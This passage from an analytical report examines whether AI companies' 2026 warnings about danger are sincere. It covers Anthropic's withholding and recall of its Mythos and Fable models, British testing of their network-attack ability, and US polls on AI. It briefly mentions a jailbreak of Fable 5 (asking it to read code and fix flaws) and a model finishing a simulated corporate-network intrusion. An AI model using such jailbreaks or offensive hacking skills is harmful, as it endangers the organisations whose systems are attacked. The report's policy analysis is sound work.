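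Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues from the left that insiders who warn of extinction are really claiming that their work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) finds the same promotional effect in system cards, which developers publish voluntarily to describe a model's training and failures. OpenAI's card for GPT-4 included an unsettling anecdote about the model's behavior but left out the prompts and human interventions that had helped produce it. Writers then retold the anecdote as a sign of what AI could do, and the article suggests that such retellings are better advertising than a company could buy.

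Professional communicators are less sure that fear is good for business. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America*, published in March 2026, called the message effective for raising money but frightening to consumers. Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, said the motives were mixed: "It's part fundraising, it's part justifying their existence", with some audience engagement and probably a little ego. Paul Keary, who runs the consultancy Teneo, said some executives see the warnings as honest concern. Several AI chief executives told Axios privately that they feared a movement to ban AI by the 2028 election. Their fear is some evidence against the idea that the warnings are a deliberate sales tactic, though they may have misjudged how strongly the public would react.

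Under this theory, a calculating company would frighten investors and soothe consumers. AI advertising to consumers does look soothing. Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes that included efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. Other advertisements offered help with book clubs and children's fan letters. But a company trying to frighten investors would emphasize the risk of extinction to them, and Anthropic's share prospectus mentioned it only briefly and, in Mowshowitz's reading, played it down. This is only moderate evidence against the theory, because lawyers discourage boasting in such documents.

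The warnings have not driven investors away. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026 at a valuation of $380 billion, and by June investors had valued it at $965 billion in a further round. This doesn't show that the warnings attracted the money, because Anthropic also released much stronger models in those months, and OpenAI approached its own listing with a softer message on jobs.

Recruitment is a better explanation, since Newton had already observed that Anthropic's sense of doom attracts talent. But using warnings to recruit is risky for an employer that doesn't mean them. People who join because they fear extinction are likely to notice if the company stops caring about it, and some will say so in public, as Coxon did.

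In late September the Associated Press asked what the companies stood to gain. Its report, published by ABC News as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), cited the November elections and the coming share sales. It said the companies were treating Coxon's resignation as a chance to present themselves as cautious leaders just when they needed new capital. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had been calling for regulation for several years, and an OpenAI spokesperson cited its recent pause in training.

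Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the AP that talk of existential risk had again pushed aside present dangers, such as military systems already used to kill people. The linguist Emily Bender had made a similar complaint in May. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes her as describing a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" that draws attention away from environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers. The charge of distraction does not fit some of the September warnings well. The AP listed uncontrolled hacking by AI among the neglected subjects, yet Amodei had cited the attack on Hugging Face as one of his two reasons for slowing down. The charge is more apt for military uses and data centres, because his argument for a slower pace did not rely on them.

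### Favourable rules and protection from blame

Regulatory capture often works through fixed costs. If a new law required an annual safety audit costing $20 million, a company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1% of it on the audit, while a start-up with revenue of $100 million would spend 20%. The larger company might therefore welcome the law even if the audit did nothing for safety. David Sacks has accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

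A company seeking regulatory capture would support rules that hurt smaller rivals and resist those that mainly constrained itself. The record is mixed. In 2024 Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, an early attempt at binding safety rules for AI, and the governor vetoed it. A company seeking capture would be likely to warn about the danger in general while fighting a particular law, but so would one that simply dislikes regulation. By autumn 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were asking for independent testing before release. Anthropic says its proposals apply only to frontier models, which would spare most start-ups, but they could still hurt a challenger that was about to reach the frontier.

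Emphasizing safety might protect the leading companies from competition even without a law. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, thinks it can make them look like the safest bet for investors and for suppliers of chips and computing power, who then have less reason to back smaller companies. *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI’s controlled* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) quotes him as saying, "They're creating a wall or a moat within this sector." The warnings may well have this effect, but it is harder to show that this is their purpose, because a company that really was more careful would gain the same advantage.

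The last explanation is that developers warn to protect themselves against later blame. If so, their written warnings should be broad and vague, like Anthropic's very long list of risks for investors. But this doesn't explain Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence, which a lawyer would be unlikely to advise staff to publish. Warnings also offer limited protection, because people harmed by an AI system never agreed to the risk, and a company that has called its own product potentially lethal cannot easily claim it didn't know of the danger.

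### What a warning is worth

A listener can't see a speaker's motives, but she can compare how likely sincere and insincere speakers are to do what this speaker did. Suppose she thinks a speaker is equally likely to be sincere or insincere, and that 90% of sincere speakers and 60% of insincere ones would issue a warning. Out of 100 speakers of each kind, 90 sincere and 60 insincere ones would warn. Since 90 of those 150 are sincere, a warning raises her confidence that the speaker is sincere only from 50% to 60%.

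Now suppose the speaker does something expensive, such as giving up a fortune, which 50% of sincere speakers and 5% of insincere ones would do. Of 100 speakers of each kind, 50 sincere and five insincere ones would do it, so a speaker who does it has a 91% chance (50 out of 55) of being sincere. Coxon's resignation is a costly signal of this kind. In general, the listener multiplies her odds that the speaker is sincere by the ratio of the two percentages, which is 1.5 for the warning and 10 for the act. The expense matters only because it deters insincere people more than sincere ones. She would learn little from an act that was ruinous for everyone, or from one that brought publicity worth as much as the speaker gave up.

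The same arithmetic shows why a warning can backfire. Half of sincere speakers don't take the expensive step, compared with 95% of insincere ones, so not taking it is evidence that a speaker is insincere. The last column below covers speakers who warn but don't take the step. It assumes that, within each group, people who warn are as likely as others to take it.

| Listener's confidence beforehand | After a warning | After the costly act | After a warning and no costly act |
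|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 53% | 8% |
| 50% | 60% | 91% | 44% |
| 90% | 93% | 99% | 88% |

A listener with an open mind becomes slightly more suspicious of someone who warns and then carries on as usual. This might be part of Amodei's "crisis of trust". It also follows that the developers' admirers and critics can watch the same behavior, reason correctly, and still disagree, because they started with such different views of the developers.

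Nobody knows the percentages for real companies, but three episodes from 2026 give some indication of what an insincere company would have done in the same position.

### Holding back Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it to the public, saying it was too good at hacking. Instead it offered the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could fix weaknesses in their software first. As part of this programme, called Project Glasswing, Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

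Altman called the way Anthropic, his closest competitor, promoted Mythos "fear-based marketing". As quoted in Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*, he compared it to building a bomb and then selling a shelter for $100 million, but only to customers the bomb-maker chose. He granted that some of the safety concerns were real. His comparison is a little unfair because Anthropic was giving away $100 million in credits, though free credits can also attract customers.

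Others doubted that Anthropic's Mythos model was so dangerous. LeCun dismissed the reaction as "drama" and said that smaller or cheaper models could get similar results, according to Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes a sceptic who thought the announcement "smells overhyped", partly because outsiders could not test the model. AI Productivity's *Anthropic's Safety Claims for Mythos Preview Face Developer Pushback* reported that some developers suspected Anthropic was short of computing power and had presented this as caution.

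The British government's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated attack on a company network. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. Because the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, the institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

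In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The review distinguishes finding a flaw in software from building an exploit, a working method of attack that uses the flaw. At building exploits, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Some sceptics who had found it no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had looked at results from an earlier version.

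The evidence on finding flaws was much less clear. In May, serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 notable organisations rose to 262% above their 2025 level, but those organisations had also started spending far more on looking for them. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited piece of software, used the model, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Their lead developer saw no sign that it was better than the tools they already had.

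So Anthropic's central claim was true, at least for exploits, although a company can exaggerate its other claims or choose a true one because it sells. The restriction was moderate evidence that Anthropic was sincere. Anthropic gave up public sales of its best model for nine weeks. But the credits cost it less than their face value, which depends on its own prices, and it gained worldwide publicity and close contact with some of the largest buyers of software. If we guess that 70% of sincere companies and 35% of insincere ones would have done the same, a listener who was 50% confident of Anthropic's sincerity would become 67% confident.

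*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* describes a precedent from 2019, when OpenAI promoted a model called GPT-2 while withholding it because people might use it to produce disinformation and spam. OpenAI published the full model nine months later without disaster. Amodei had helped build GPT-2, so a reader could reasonably conclude that he had learned how much attention a withheld model attracts. He could equally have kept a habit of caution, for which there was a much better reason by 2026.

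### The release and the recall

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Fable 5 came with new safeguards that blocked requests for help with hacking and sensitive biology, and Anthropic admitted that many users found them too broad. If Anthropic's only problem had been a shortage of computing power, it would have had no reason to annoy its customers with these safeguards, so they are some evidence against the developers' theory.

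Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the restricted version, from all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government never published the order, but Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that an official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent it.

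Anthropic gave its side in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. The company believed that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards, which amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. It argued that other companies' models could do the same without a jailbreak, and that a government that applied this standard generally would stop nearly every new release in the industry. It repeated that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

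Neither Anthropic's withdrawal of the models nor its protest is evidence that it believed its own warnings. An insincere company would also have obeyed the order. A sincere company could still object to a secret order based on a minor finding, and an insincere one would object to any order. Keeping the models offline after the government relented would have been better evidence, but Anthropic restored access on 1 July, after it had added further safeguards and the Commerce Department had lifted the controls, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

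The episode is more useful as evidence that warnings can hurt the company that issues them. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, who thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by describing its product as a weapon: "They wrote the legal predicate themselves and called it a brand." If he was right, Anthropic lost the use of its two best models for almost three weeks because it had talked about their danger, shortly after it had filed confidentially to sell shares. That is a problem for the theory that the warnings were shrewd marketing or legal protection, because a company guided only by self-interest would then have had a reason to tone them down. Amodei's warnings grew stronger in September.

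Girnus may have been wrong about the cause, however. Some observers thought the administration was punishing Anthropic for its earlier refusal to sell its models to the Pentagon for "any lawful purpose". The company had wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In February Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and in March the Pentagon barred defence contractors from using them in government work. The refusal has probably hurt Anthropic more than anything else it has done, and few insincere companies would have persisted with it. But it is evidence of sincerity about weapons and surveillance, and someone could feel strongly about both while dismissing extinction as a fantasy.

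### Carrying on releasing

Many people doubt the warnings mainly because developers keep selling the technology they say they fear. The strength of this evidence depends on whether a sincere developer would stop. If the race argument is correct, most sincere developers would continue. Suppose 80% of them would, along with 99% of insincere ones. If a listener was initially 50% confident that a developer was sincere, her confidence would fall only to 45%. If she rejects the race argument, she might expect just 30% of sincere developers to continue, and her confidence would fall to 23%.

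People who argue about whether Amodei or Altman is sincere are therefore often arguing about the race without realising it. A company could also gain credibility by stopping. With the first pair of figures, 20% of sincere developers and 1% of insincere ones would halt, so a halt would raise the listener's confidence that a developer is sincere to 95%. Brief pauses after an accident, like OpenAI's in September, are much weaker evidence of sincerity, because an insincere company also needs to find out what went wrong.

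### Mixed motives and true warnings

Most people have more than one motive for what they say, and motives also differ within a company. The founder may be frightened while the lawyers want protection and the sales staff want attention, and all of them can approve the same sentence. Selection also explains some of what critics attribute to scheming. People who think AI will be immensely powerful are the most likely to start an AI company, and investors who agree with them are the most likely to fund it. The company will then most often repeat the true statements that also help it, so its public statements can end up suiting its interests without anyone lying.

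Motives also change over time. Altman sounded alarmed in 2015. Shortly before OpenAI's board briefly dismissed him in November 2023, he said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct", and he did not mention extinction in a September 2024 blog post about the future of AI. His fear faded as his company grew and came under pressure from investors and regulators, so convenience explains his record better than it explains Amodei's, though he may have learned something reassuring from the models. Amodei also became more optimistic for a time, publishing a long essay in October 2024 on how well things could go, but he then returned to warning at greater length than before.

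Even a wholly self-interested warning may be true. If a company would call its product dangerous whether or not it was, the warning provides no information about the danger and shouldn't change a listener's estimate of it. Critics often lower their estimate instead, treating a motive for the warning as evidence of safety.

People who play down the danger also have financial interests. Huang's company sells AI chips, and Sacks, who blames the calls for a slowdown on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", is a venture capitalist. Anyone who disregards Amodei because he profits from AI should disregard them too, and turn to people who can examine the models and have nothing to sell. The British testers who examined Mythos Preview reached a more limited conclusion than either Anthropic's announcement or LeCun's dismissal, and they did not need to know why Anthropic had raised the alarm.

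## What the public believes and misunderstands about AI

Most people can't test an AI model or question its makers, so their opinion of AI depends on what they use, what they hear and whom they believe. In the United States, that opinion was mostly unfavourable by late 2026. The AP-NORC Center, run jointly by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, polled 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, about two weeks after Coxon's resignation. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) chose "too quickly".

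Other pollsters had asked how fast AI is advancing earlier in the year. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports a January result for registered voters, and Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February result for all adults. YouGov (2026) repeated the question in May.

| Poll | Date in 2026 | Too fast | Too slow |
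|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | January | About 60% | 6% |
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February | 63% | 2% |
| YouGov | 9–11 May | 71% | 2% |
| AP-NORC, in Labow | 24–28 September | 64% | 8% |

The answer options in a poll seem to affect how many people call the pace of AI development about right more than how many call it too fast. Pew let respondents say they were not sure, and 16% did, while 19% called the pace about right. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 27% called it about right in the AP-NORC poll, where nearly everyone gave an opinion. The polls were seven months apart, so wording may not explain the whole difference.

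In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five recent surveys for Our World in Data because he distrusts conclusions that rest on one question. All five found more negative views of AI than positive ones. In Pew's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle answer. A journalist could accurately report from these figures either that hardly anyone is mainly excited or that nearly half of Americans are not mainly worried.

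Someone who puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 2% can reasonably be very concerned about it without expecting it. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used a mid-2023 survey of 1,099 adults that included the statement "AI is likely to cause human extinction". On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), the average answer was 3.86, slightly toward disagreement. Respondents agreed more strongly that AI may harm future generations, with an average of 5.07.

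The argument that the United States must stay ahead of China in AI has so far had more success with officials than with voters. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press he could picture "a train of self-driving trucks" on the motorway day and night. Only about half of adults in the poll gave the same priority to innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. In a Fox News poll, eight in ten voters preferred careful development to rapid advances meant to keep ahead of countries like China.

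People also worry about everyday costs. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* mentions a Politico poll in which 29% named higher electricity bills as their greatest concern, compared with 21% who named job loss.

People in most other countries like AI better. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reported in September that Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries. In the same study, people in wealthy countries with many daily users tended to fear more for the future. Gallup calls this the "Paradox of the Worried West", as quoted in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026). It is less of a paradox if people judge what AI does for them separately from what it does to society. The pattern can't show that using AI makes people afraid, because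 rich countries differ from poor ones in many other ways, including how many people do office work.

### The gap between experts and the public

Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts for its 2025 report, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*. The two groups differed widely on how AI would affect jobs and the economy. Their views were much closer on elections and news, where few people in either group expected AI to do any good.

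Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, discussed the figures with the podcast host Robert Wiblin in September 2025. Fifty-six percent of the public were highly concerned that AI would lead to job losses, compared with 25% of experts. Only 13% of the public were willing to trust AI with important decisions, compared with 51% of experts. Neither group had much faith in the government or the companies to regulate AI.

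The experts also misjudged the public. Nearly 80% of them thought that Americans interact with AI several times a day or more, but 27% of adults said they did. Some of the gap may exist because people don't always know when they are dealing with AI. But a developer who thinks people use AI that often is likely to overestimate how much benefit they have felt.

When Pew asked people to describe AI's main risks in their own words, many wrote about the loss of human abilities, and others about losing control of the technology. A notable share mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*. One schoolteacher feared that children would hand every difficulty to a machine and never feel "the struggle of what real learning is". Altman's account of what the industry has failed to explain covered extinction and jobs but not this worry, which neither a basic income nor a kill switch would address.

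People also distinguish sharply between uses of AI. In Pew's surveys, majorities said AI should play no role in advising people about their faith in God (73%), judging whether two people could fall in love (66%), or making decisions about how to govern the country (60%). Yet 70% were happy for AI to search for financial crimes, and 61% were happy for it to help identify suspects. Yam interprets this to mean that people accept AI for sifting large amounts of data, as in weather forecasting or developing medicines, and reject it in the most personal parts of life.

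Yam's evidence suggests that people don't always fear new technology. In 1999, when roughly 40% of Americans used the internet, 62% told Pew they liked having so much information available, and some of their complaints were about slow connections. She thinks one difference is that people chose to go online, but they encounter AI without asking for it and sometimes without knowing. Wiblin added that people who disliked smartphones could do without one, whereas a worker replaced by AI cannot opt out.

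Only 21% of respondents said people make AI out to be a bigger deal than it is, while 36% said people make too little of it.

### The assumptions behind the answers

Polls record opinions. The FrameWorks Institute, an American non-profit that advises campaigners on communication, studies the assumptions from which people reason their way to them. Conklin, L’Hôte and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating About the Social Implications of AI*, interviewed 25 members of the public for two hours each, concentrating on AI in policing, child welfare and health care. They identified five obstacles to public understanding:

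- People used "AI" to mean any impressive new technology. They thought of Fitbits and Amazon's Alexa but seldom of Google's search engine.
- They did not know how an algorithm makes a prediction. Some imagined constant surveillance and others something like a fortune-teller.
- They kept asking whether AI would replace humans, and rarely asked how institutions should use it.
- They thought the main unfairness was that some people couldn't afford AI, and overlooked the bias that algorithms can pick up from society.
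- They wanted rules to stop "bad actors", which led them to underestimate the need for broader regulation.

Several of these mistakes make AI look better than it is. People who mistook prediction for surveillance generally approved of it, and one suggested implanting chips in at-risk children so that social workers could monitor them at all hours. The researchers were surprised that almost nobody mentioned Big Brother. Pew's finding that most people accept AI for identifying suspects fits this pattern. Police have made more arrests in some Black neighbourhoods because they patrolled them more heavily, and an algorithm that learns from arrest records will send police back to those neighbourhoods. The study used only 25 interviews, all from before ChatGPT, so it can show that people reason in these ways but not how many do.

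The FrameWorks Institute then looked for messages that would change such assumptions. *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) gives its recommendations, which draw on research with 8,255 people. Of these, 7,867 took part in three online survey experiments. In these experiments, each participant either read one short message for at least 30 seconds or read nothing, and then rated statements about AI.

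Some of the 32 messages defined AI as a computer process for finding patterns in large amounts of data. Others described the people who choose the data and check the results, appealed to fairness or justice, or blamed a system rigged by the wealthy. Several used a metaphor, such as AI echoing society's biases.

The most successful messages changed beliefs by a few per cent, according to the FrameWorks Institute's May 2026 methods supplement. Compared with the control group, participants who read that AI echoes the interests of powerful people agreed 6.5% more that biased generative AI causes harm. A version that mentioned only society's biases raised agreement by 1.75%. Two messages about human involvement lowered agreement that AI doesn't need humans, by 4.4% and 6.2%.

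These results need some caution because 32 messages and five sets of questions allowed the researchers to make 160 comparisons. At their usual threshold of 5%, about eight would look significant by chance even if no message had any effect. The survey experiments also ran from July 2022 to March 2023, so some participants answered before ChatGPT's release and the rest within four months after it.

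The questionnaires also asked about support for regulation, including independent audits of training data and a right to sue companies over harmful products. FrameWorks published graphs of changes in understanding but none of changes in support for these policies. The omission suggests, though it doesn't prove, that support didn't change and that teaching people about bias in AI is easier than changing what they want the government to do about it.

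FrameWorks treats the fear of an AI takeover as a misconception. Some interview and focus group participants who had argued that AI could one day take over seemed reassured when they read that it has no consciousness. They had little reason to be, because a chess program can beat its opponent without being aware of anything, and Altman's 2015 argument about extinction required only a capable system with a goal and no regard for people.

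The institute also wants the public to see AI as a tool that humans control. Severin Field's survey found AI researchers divided on that point, and Hubinger and Christiano fear it will stop being true. The recommended definition might help someone who imagines an angry robot, but it also steers readers toward one side of a dispute among experts.

### Failures that people notice and miss

Many people now know AI mainly from using it, which shows them some of its faults but not others. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, surveyed 960 Americans in August 2025 about an imaginary chatbot called Waso. Each participant read one of 24 scenarios, many of them adapted from real incidents. In one, the participant is cooking for a friend with a nut allergy and asks Waso for recipes. Some participants read only this much and had to say what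 could go wrong. Others also read that Waso recommended a cereal containing nuts.

Participants who had to predict the failure usually thought of something visible in the chatbot's answer. Invented facts, which researchers call hallucinations, came up in 26.7% of responses, and poor or unsatisfactory answers in 27.8%. Participants rarely mentioned how companies collect training data or whether they are open about what a model can't do. They also seldom mentioned malicious use, though this may be because most scenarios asked them to imagine themselves as the user, and few people imagine themselves acting maliciously.

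The sample was unusually keen on AI. The recruitment notice named AI as the subject, and 93% of participants already used generative AI. More than half of their comments on its capabilities (54.8%) were entirely positive, and one participant called it "non biased and fact based". Evidently, people can use chatbots without knowing much about their weaknesses.

Participants most often said that government or regulators (48.9%) or AI companies (46.7%) should deal with the potential harms. Only 11.6% named users. Many gave more than one answer, and 29.5% wanted a joint effort. Voters in the Fox News poll on careful development were similarly divided over who should oversee AI, with 28% choosing the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president.

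### Trust in companies and in government

Americans have little confidence in any of these overseers. In January, 63% of voters told Fox News they doubted that the federal government could regulate AI properly. In the September AP-NORC poll, 39% of adults said they trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23% trusted the Democrats to do better and 21% trusted the Republicans.

Young people, at least, also distrust the heads of AI companies. The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026) reports on an August survey of people aged 18 to 34 by CNBC and Generation Lab. More than three in four did not trust Amodei to act responsibly with AI, and about 70% distrusted Altman and Mark Zuckerberg. Young people distrust both Zuckerberg, who once called fear of an AI takeover more hysterical than valid, and Amodei, who has warned about the dangers at greater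 length than any other chief executive. This fits Amodei's own view that there is a crisis of trust, but the survey did not cover older people, and some respondents may have known the men only by name.

Trust matters partly because it is correlated with people's views on regulation. Bullock and colleagues used the 2023 survey to estimate how support for slowing AI down, and for banning some advanced forms of it, varies with trust in government, in AI companies and in the technology. The table shows the difference in support between two otherwise similar people when one has one standard deviation more trust. Differences in support are also given in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers spread.

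| More trust in | Support for slowing AI down | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|
| Government | +0.23 | +0.20 |
| AI companies | −0.27 | −0.11 |
| AI technology | −0.37 | −0.39 |

People who trust the government are more willing to let it intervene, and people who trust AI companies see less need for it to. But the effect of trust in government appears only when the researchers hold the other kinds of trust constant. Without that adjustment, trust in government is almost uncorrelated with support for regulation (−0.05 and −0.01).

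People who trust government also tend to trust companies and the technology itself. Trust in government by itself goes with more support for slowing AI down, while trust in companies goes with less. For someone one standard deviation higher in both, the two effects nearly cancel (0.23 − 0.27 = −0.04). If she also trusted the technology more, the total would be −0.41. A general rise in trust would therefore probably reduce support for a slowdown.

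Perceived danger from AI had the largest effect once the researchers added it to the calculation (0.49 for slowing AI down and 0.59 for bans). The effects of trust then shrank, and trust in companies no longer predicted opposition to bans. A single survey also can't establish what causes what. Someone may want AI slowed because they distrust the companies, or may distrust the companies for not slowing down. The measure of trust in government is also partly about competence, because two of its three questions asked whether governments have the power to regulate AI.

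If trust in companies reduces support for regulation, developers have a commercial reason to restore that trust, whether or not they deserve it. Many Americans trust neither the companies nor the regulators, so they can want AI slowed down and still doubt that anybody will do it.

### Misunderstanding and disagreement

Some people mistakenly believe that chatbots are free of bias, or that an algorithm that predicts crime can see the future. Evidence could correct these beliefs, but both make AI seem better than it is, so correcting them would be more likely to reduce support for AI than to increase it. This conflicts with Altman's complaint that the industry has explained itself badly, which implies that people would think better of AI if they understood it.

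Non-users in Li's survey were more likely than users to bring up how companies collect data, and one said that generative AI is "built on the theft of intellectual properties and plagiarism". Courts may not agree that this is theft, but the respondent had noticed an issue with data collection that most of the enthusiasts overlooked.

Wilkins (2026) reports in *The More People Learn About AI, the More They Want It Out* that Americans have become both more familiar with AI and more negative about it. This does not necessarily mean that knowing more about AI makes people hostile to it, because people can become familiar with AI without learning much about it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March that use had grown while opinions had soured, and that seven in ten Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. But people did not feel better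 informed as they used AI more. In the poll's trend figures, 45% felt they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI, compared with 47% a year earlier.

The youngest adults were the most pessimistic about jobs in that poll. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) likewise found that more people, including younger adults, expect AI to harm them and society than to benefit them. Young adults' pessimism probably doesn't come from ignorance of the technology, since they grew up with digital devices and are just now looking for entry-level work.

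People can also accept much of the case for AI and still object to it. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes this mix of views in September, when 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. Of the adults who told Pew that AI has high benefits, 41% mentioned saving time or working more efficiently. They could all be right about that and still think the gain isn't worth having less control over their work or their children's education.

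Suppose a software engineer and a paralegal understand AI equally well and agree on the facts, including a forecast that it will raise national income by 5% and eliminate a third of paralegal jobs. The engineer welcomes it, but the paralegal does not. Explaining the forecast more clearly might only make her more certain of her view. She could change her mind if a law guaranteed her income or her firm promised to keep her on, because she would then have less to lose.

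## What experiments show about the effects of warnings

If a clear forecast can harden a paralegal's opposition to AI, warnings from the heads of AI companies might harden the public's. In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker argued, in a post on X and on the *All-In* podcast, that Amodei's warnings had helped to turn people against AI. Baker wrote that Amodei was about to run one of the most important companies in the world and should try to be "a more positive advocate for his own industry", PYMNTS reported. The podcast was a friendly place to make this argument, because its co-host David Sacks dislikes Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026).

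Amodei rejected both the description and the diagnosis. He said his messages were "about equally balanced between risks and benefits", and cited *Machines of Loving Grace*, his optimistic 2024 essay. In the passage that Willison copied, he blamed a distrust of companies, governments and the technology industry whose causes "go back decades". According to Ma, he also complained that social media clips make him sound gloomier than he is to attract clicks. This complaint weakens his defence, because the balance of his essays hardly matters if most people know him only from the clips.

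An ideal experiment would randomly assign people to read a warning, a hopeful message or neither, and would attribute each message to either Amodei or an independent scientist. Weeks later, it would measure how people felt about AI and the companies. Their feelings should depend mostly on the message if Baker is right, and mostly on the name attached to it if Amodei is right. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment, but several studies cover parts of it.

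### What warnings do to their readers

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran the largest experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 10,800 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, for three studies between February and June 2024. Of these, 1,500 were in Britain and the rest were in the United States. Some participants read nothing, and the others read five headlines with a few lines of text. Each person's headlines were all about catastrophe, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten the headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the groups would differ in content but not in tone.

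People who read about catastrophe rated AI as more capable of causing one. Their ratings were higher by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third, which is 6% or 7% of the scale's range. The third study also used a ten-point scale, on which the difference was 0.31 points. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and this difference was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

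Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Their main aim was to test this complaint, which Emily Bender and others have made. In the second study, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower out of ten. In the larger third study they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance. In every group, people thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe.

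Participants in these studies did not have to choose between the two worries, though. The complaint about distraction is partly about newspapers and lawmakers, and a person can hold both worries more easily than a newspaper can lead with two stories. To assess Baker's charge, it would be more useful to know whether the headlines made people dislike AI. Hoes and Gilardi asked about feelings toward AI in their second study but did not report the answers in the main text of their article.

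In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) report more direct evidence. In the first half of 2026, they gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other serious harms from AI. Afterwards, these readers viewed AI's effect on society less favourably and had less faith that testing could make AI safe. Their answers about society were about 147,000 times as probable if opinions had changed as if they had not. This ratio measures how strong the evidence of a change is, not how large the change was.

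The researchers compared these readers only with their own earlier answers, not with a group that had read something harmless. They also asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, so the change in questions could account for part of the loss of faith. They couldn't establish whether readers had become more afraid of losing control of AI, but they found evidence that expectations about AI replacing human workers had barely changed.

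The researchers included these 97 people as a side group, to check that reading could change opinions in a single session. In the main experiment, 718 others read neutral explanations of AI. Some versions used human-like language, such as a remark that nobody understands how the models "think", and the rest put the same points more mechanically. The human-like language made little or no difference to opinions, although critics have long blamed it for hype and fear. Hou and colleagues suspect that the substance of a text matters more than its style. If so, executives will not calm people by choosing their words more carefully, but they might by choosing different facts, which is closer to what Baker wants from Amodei.

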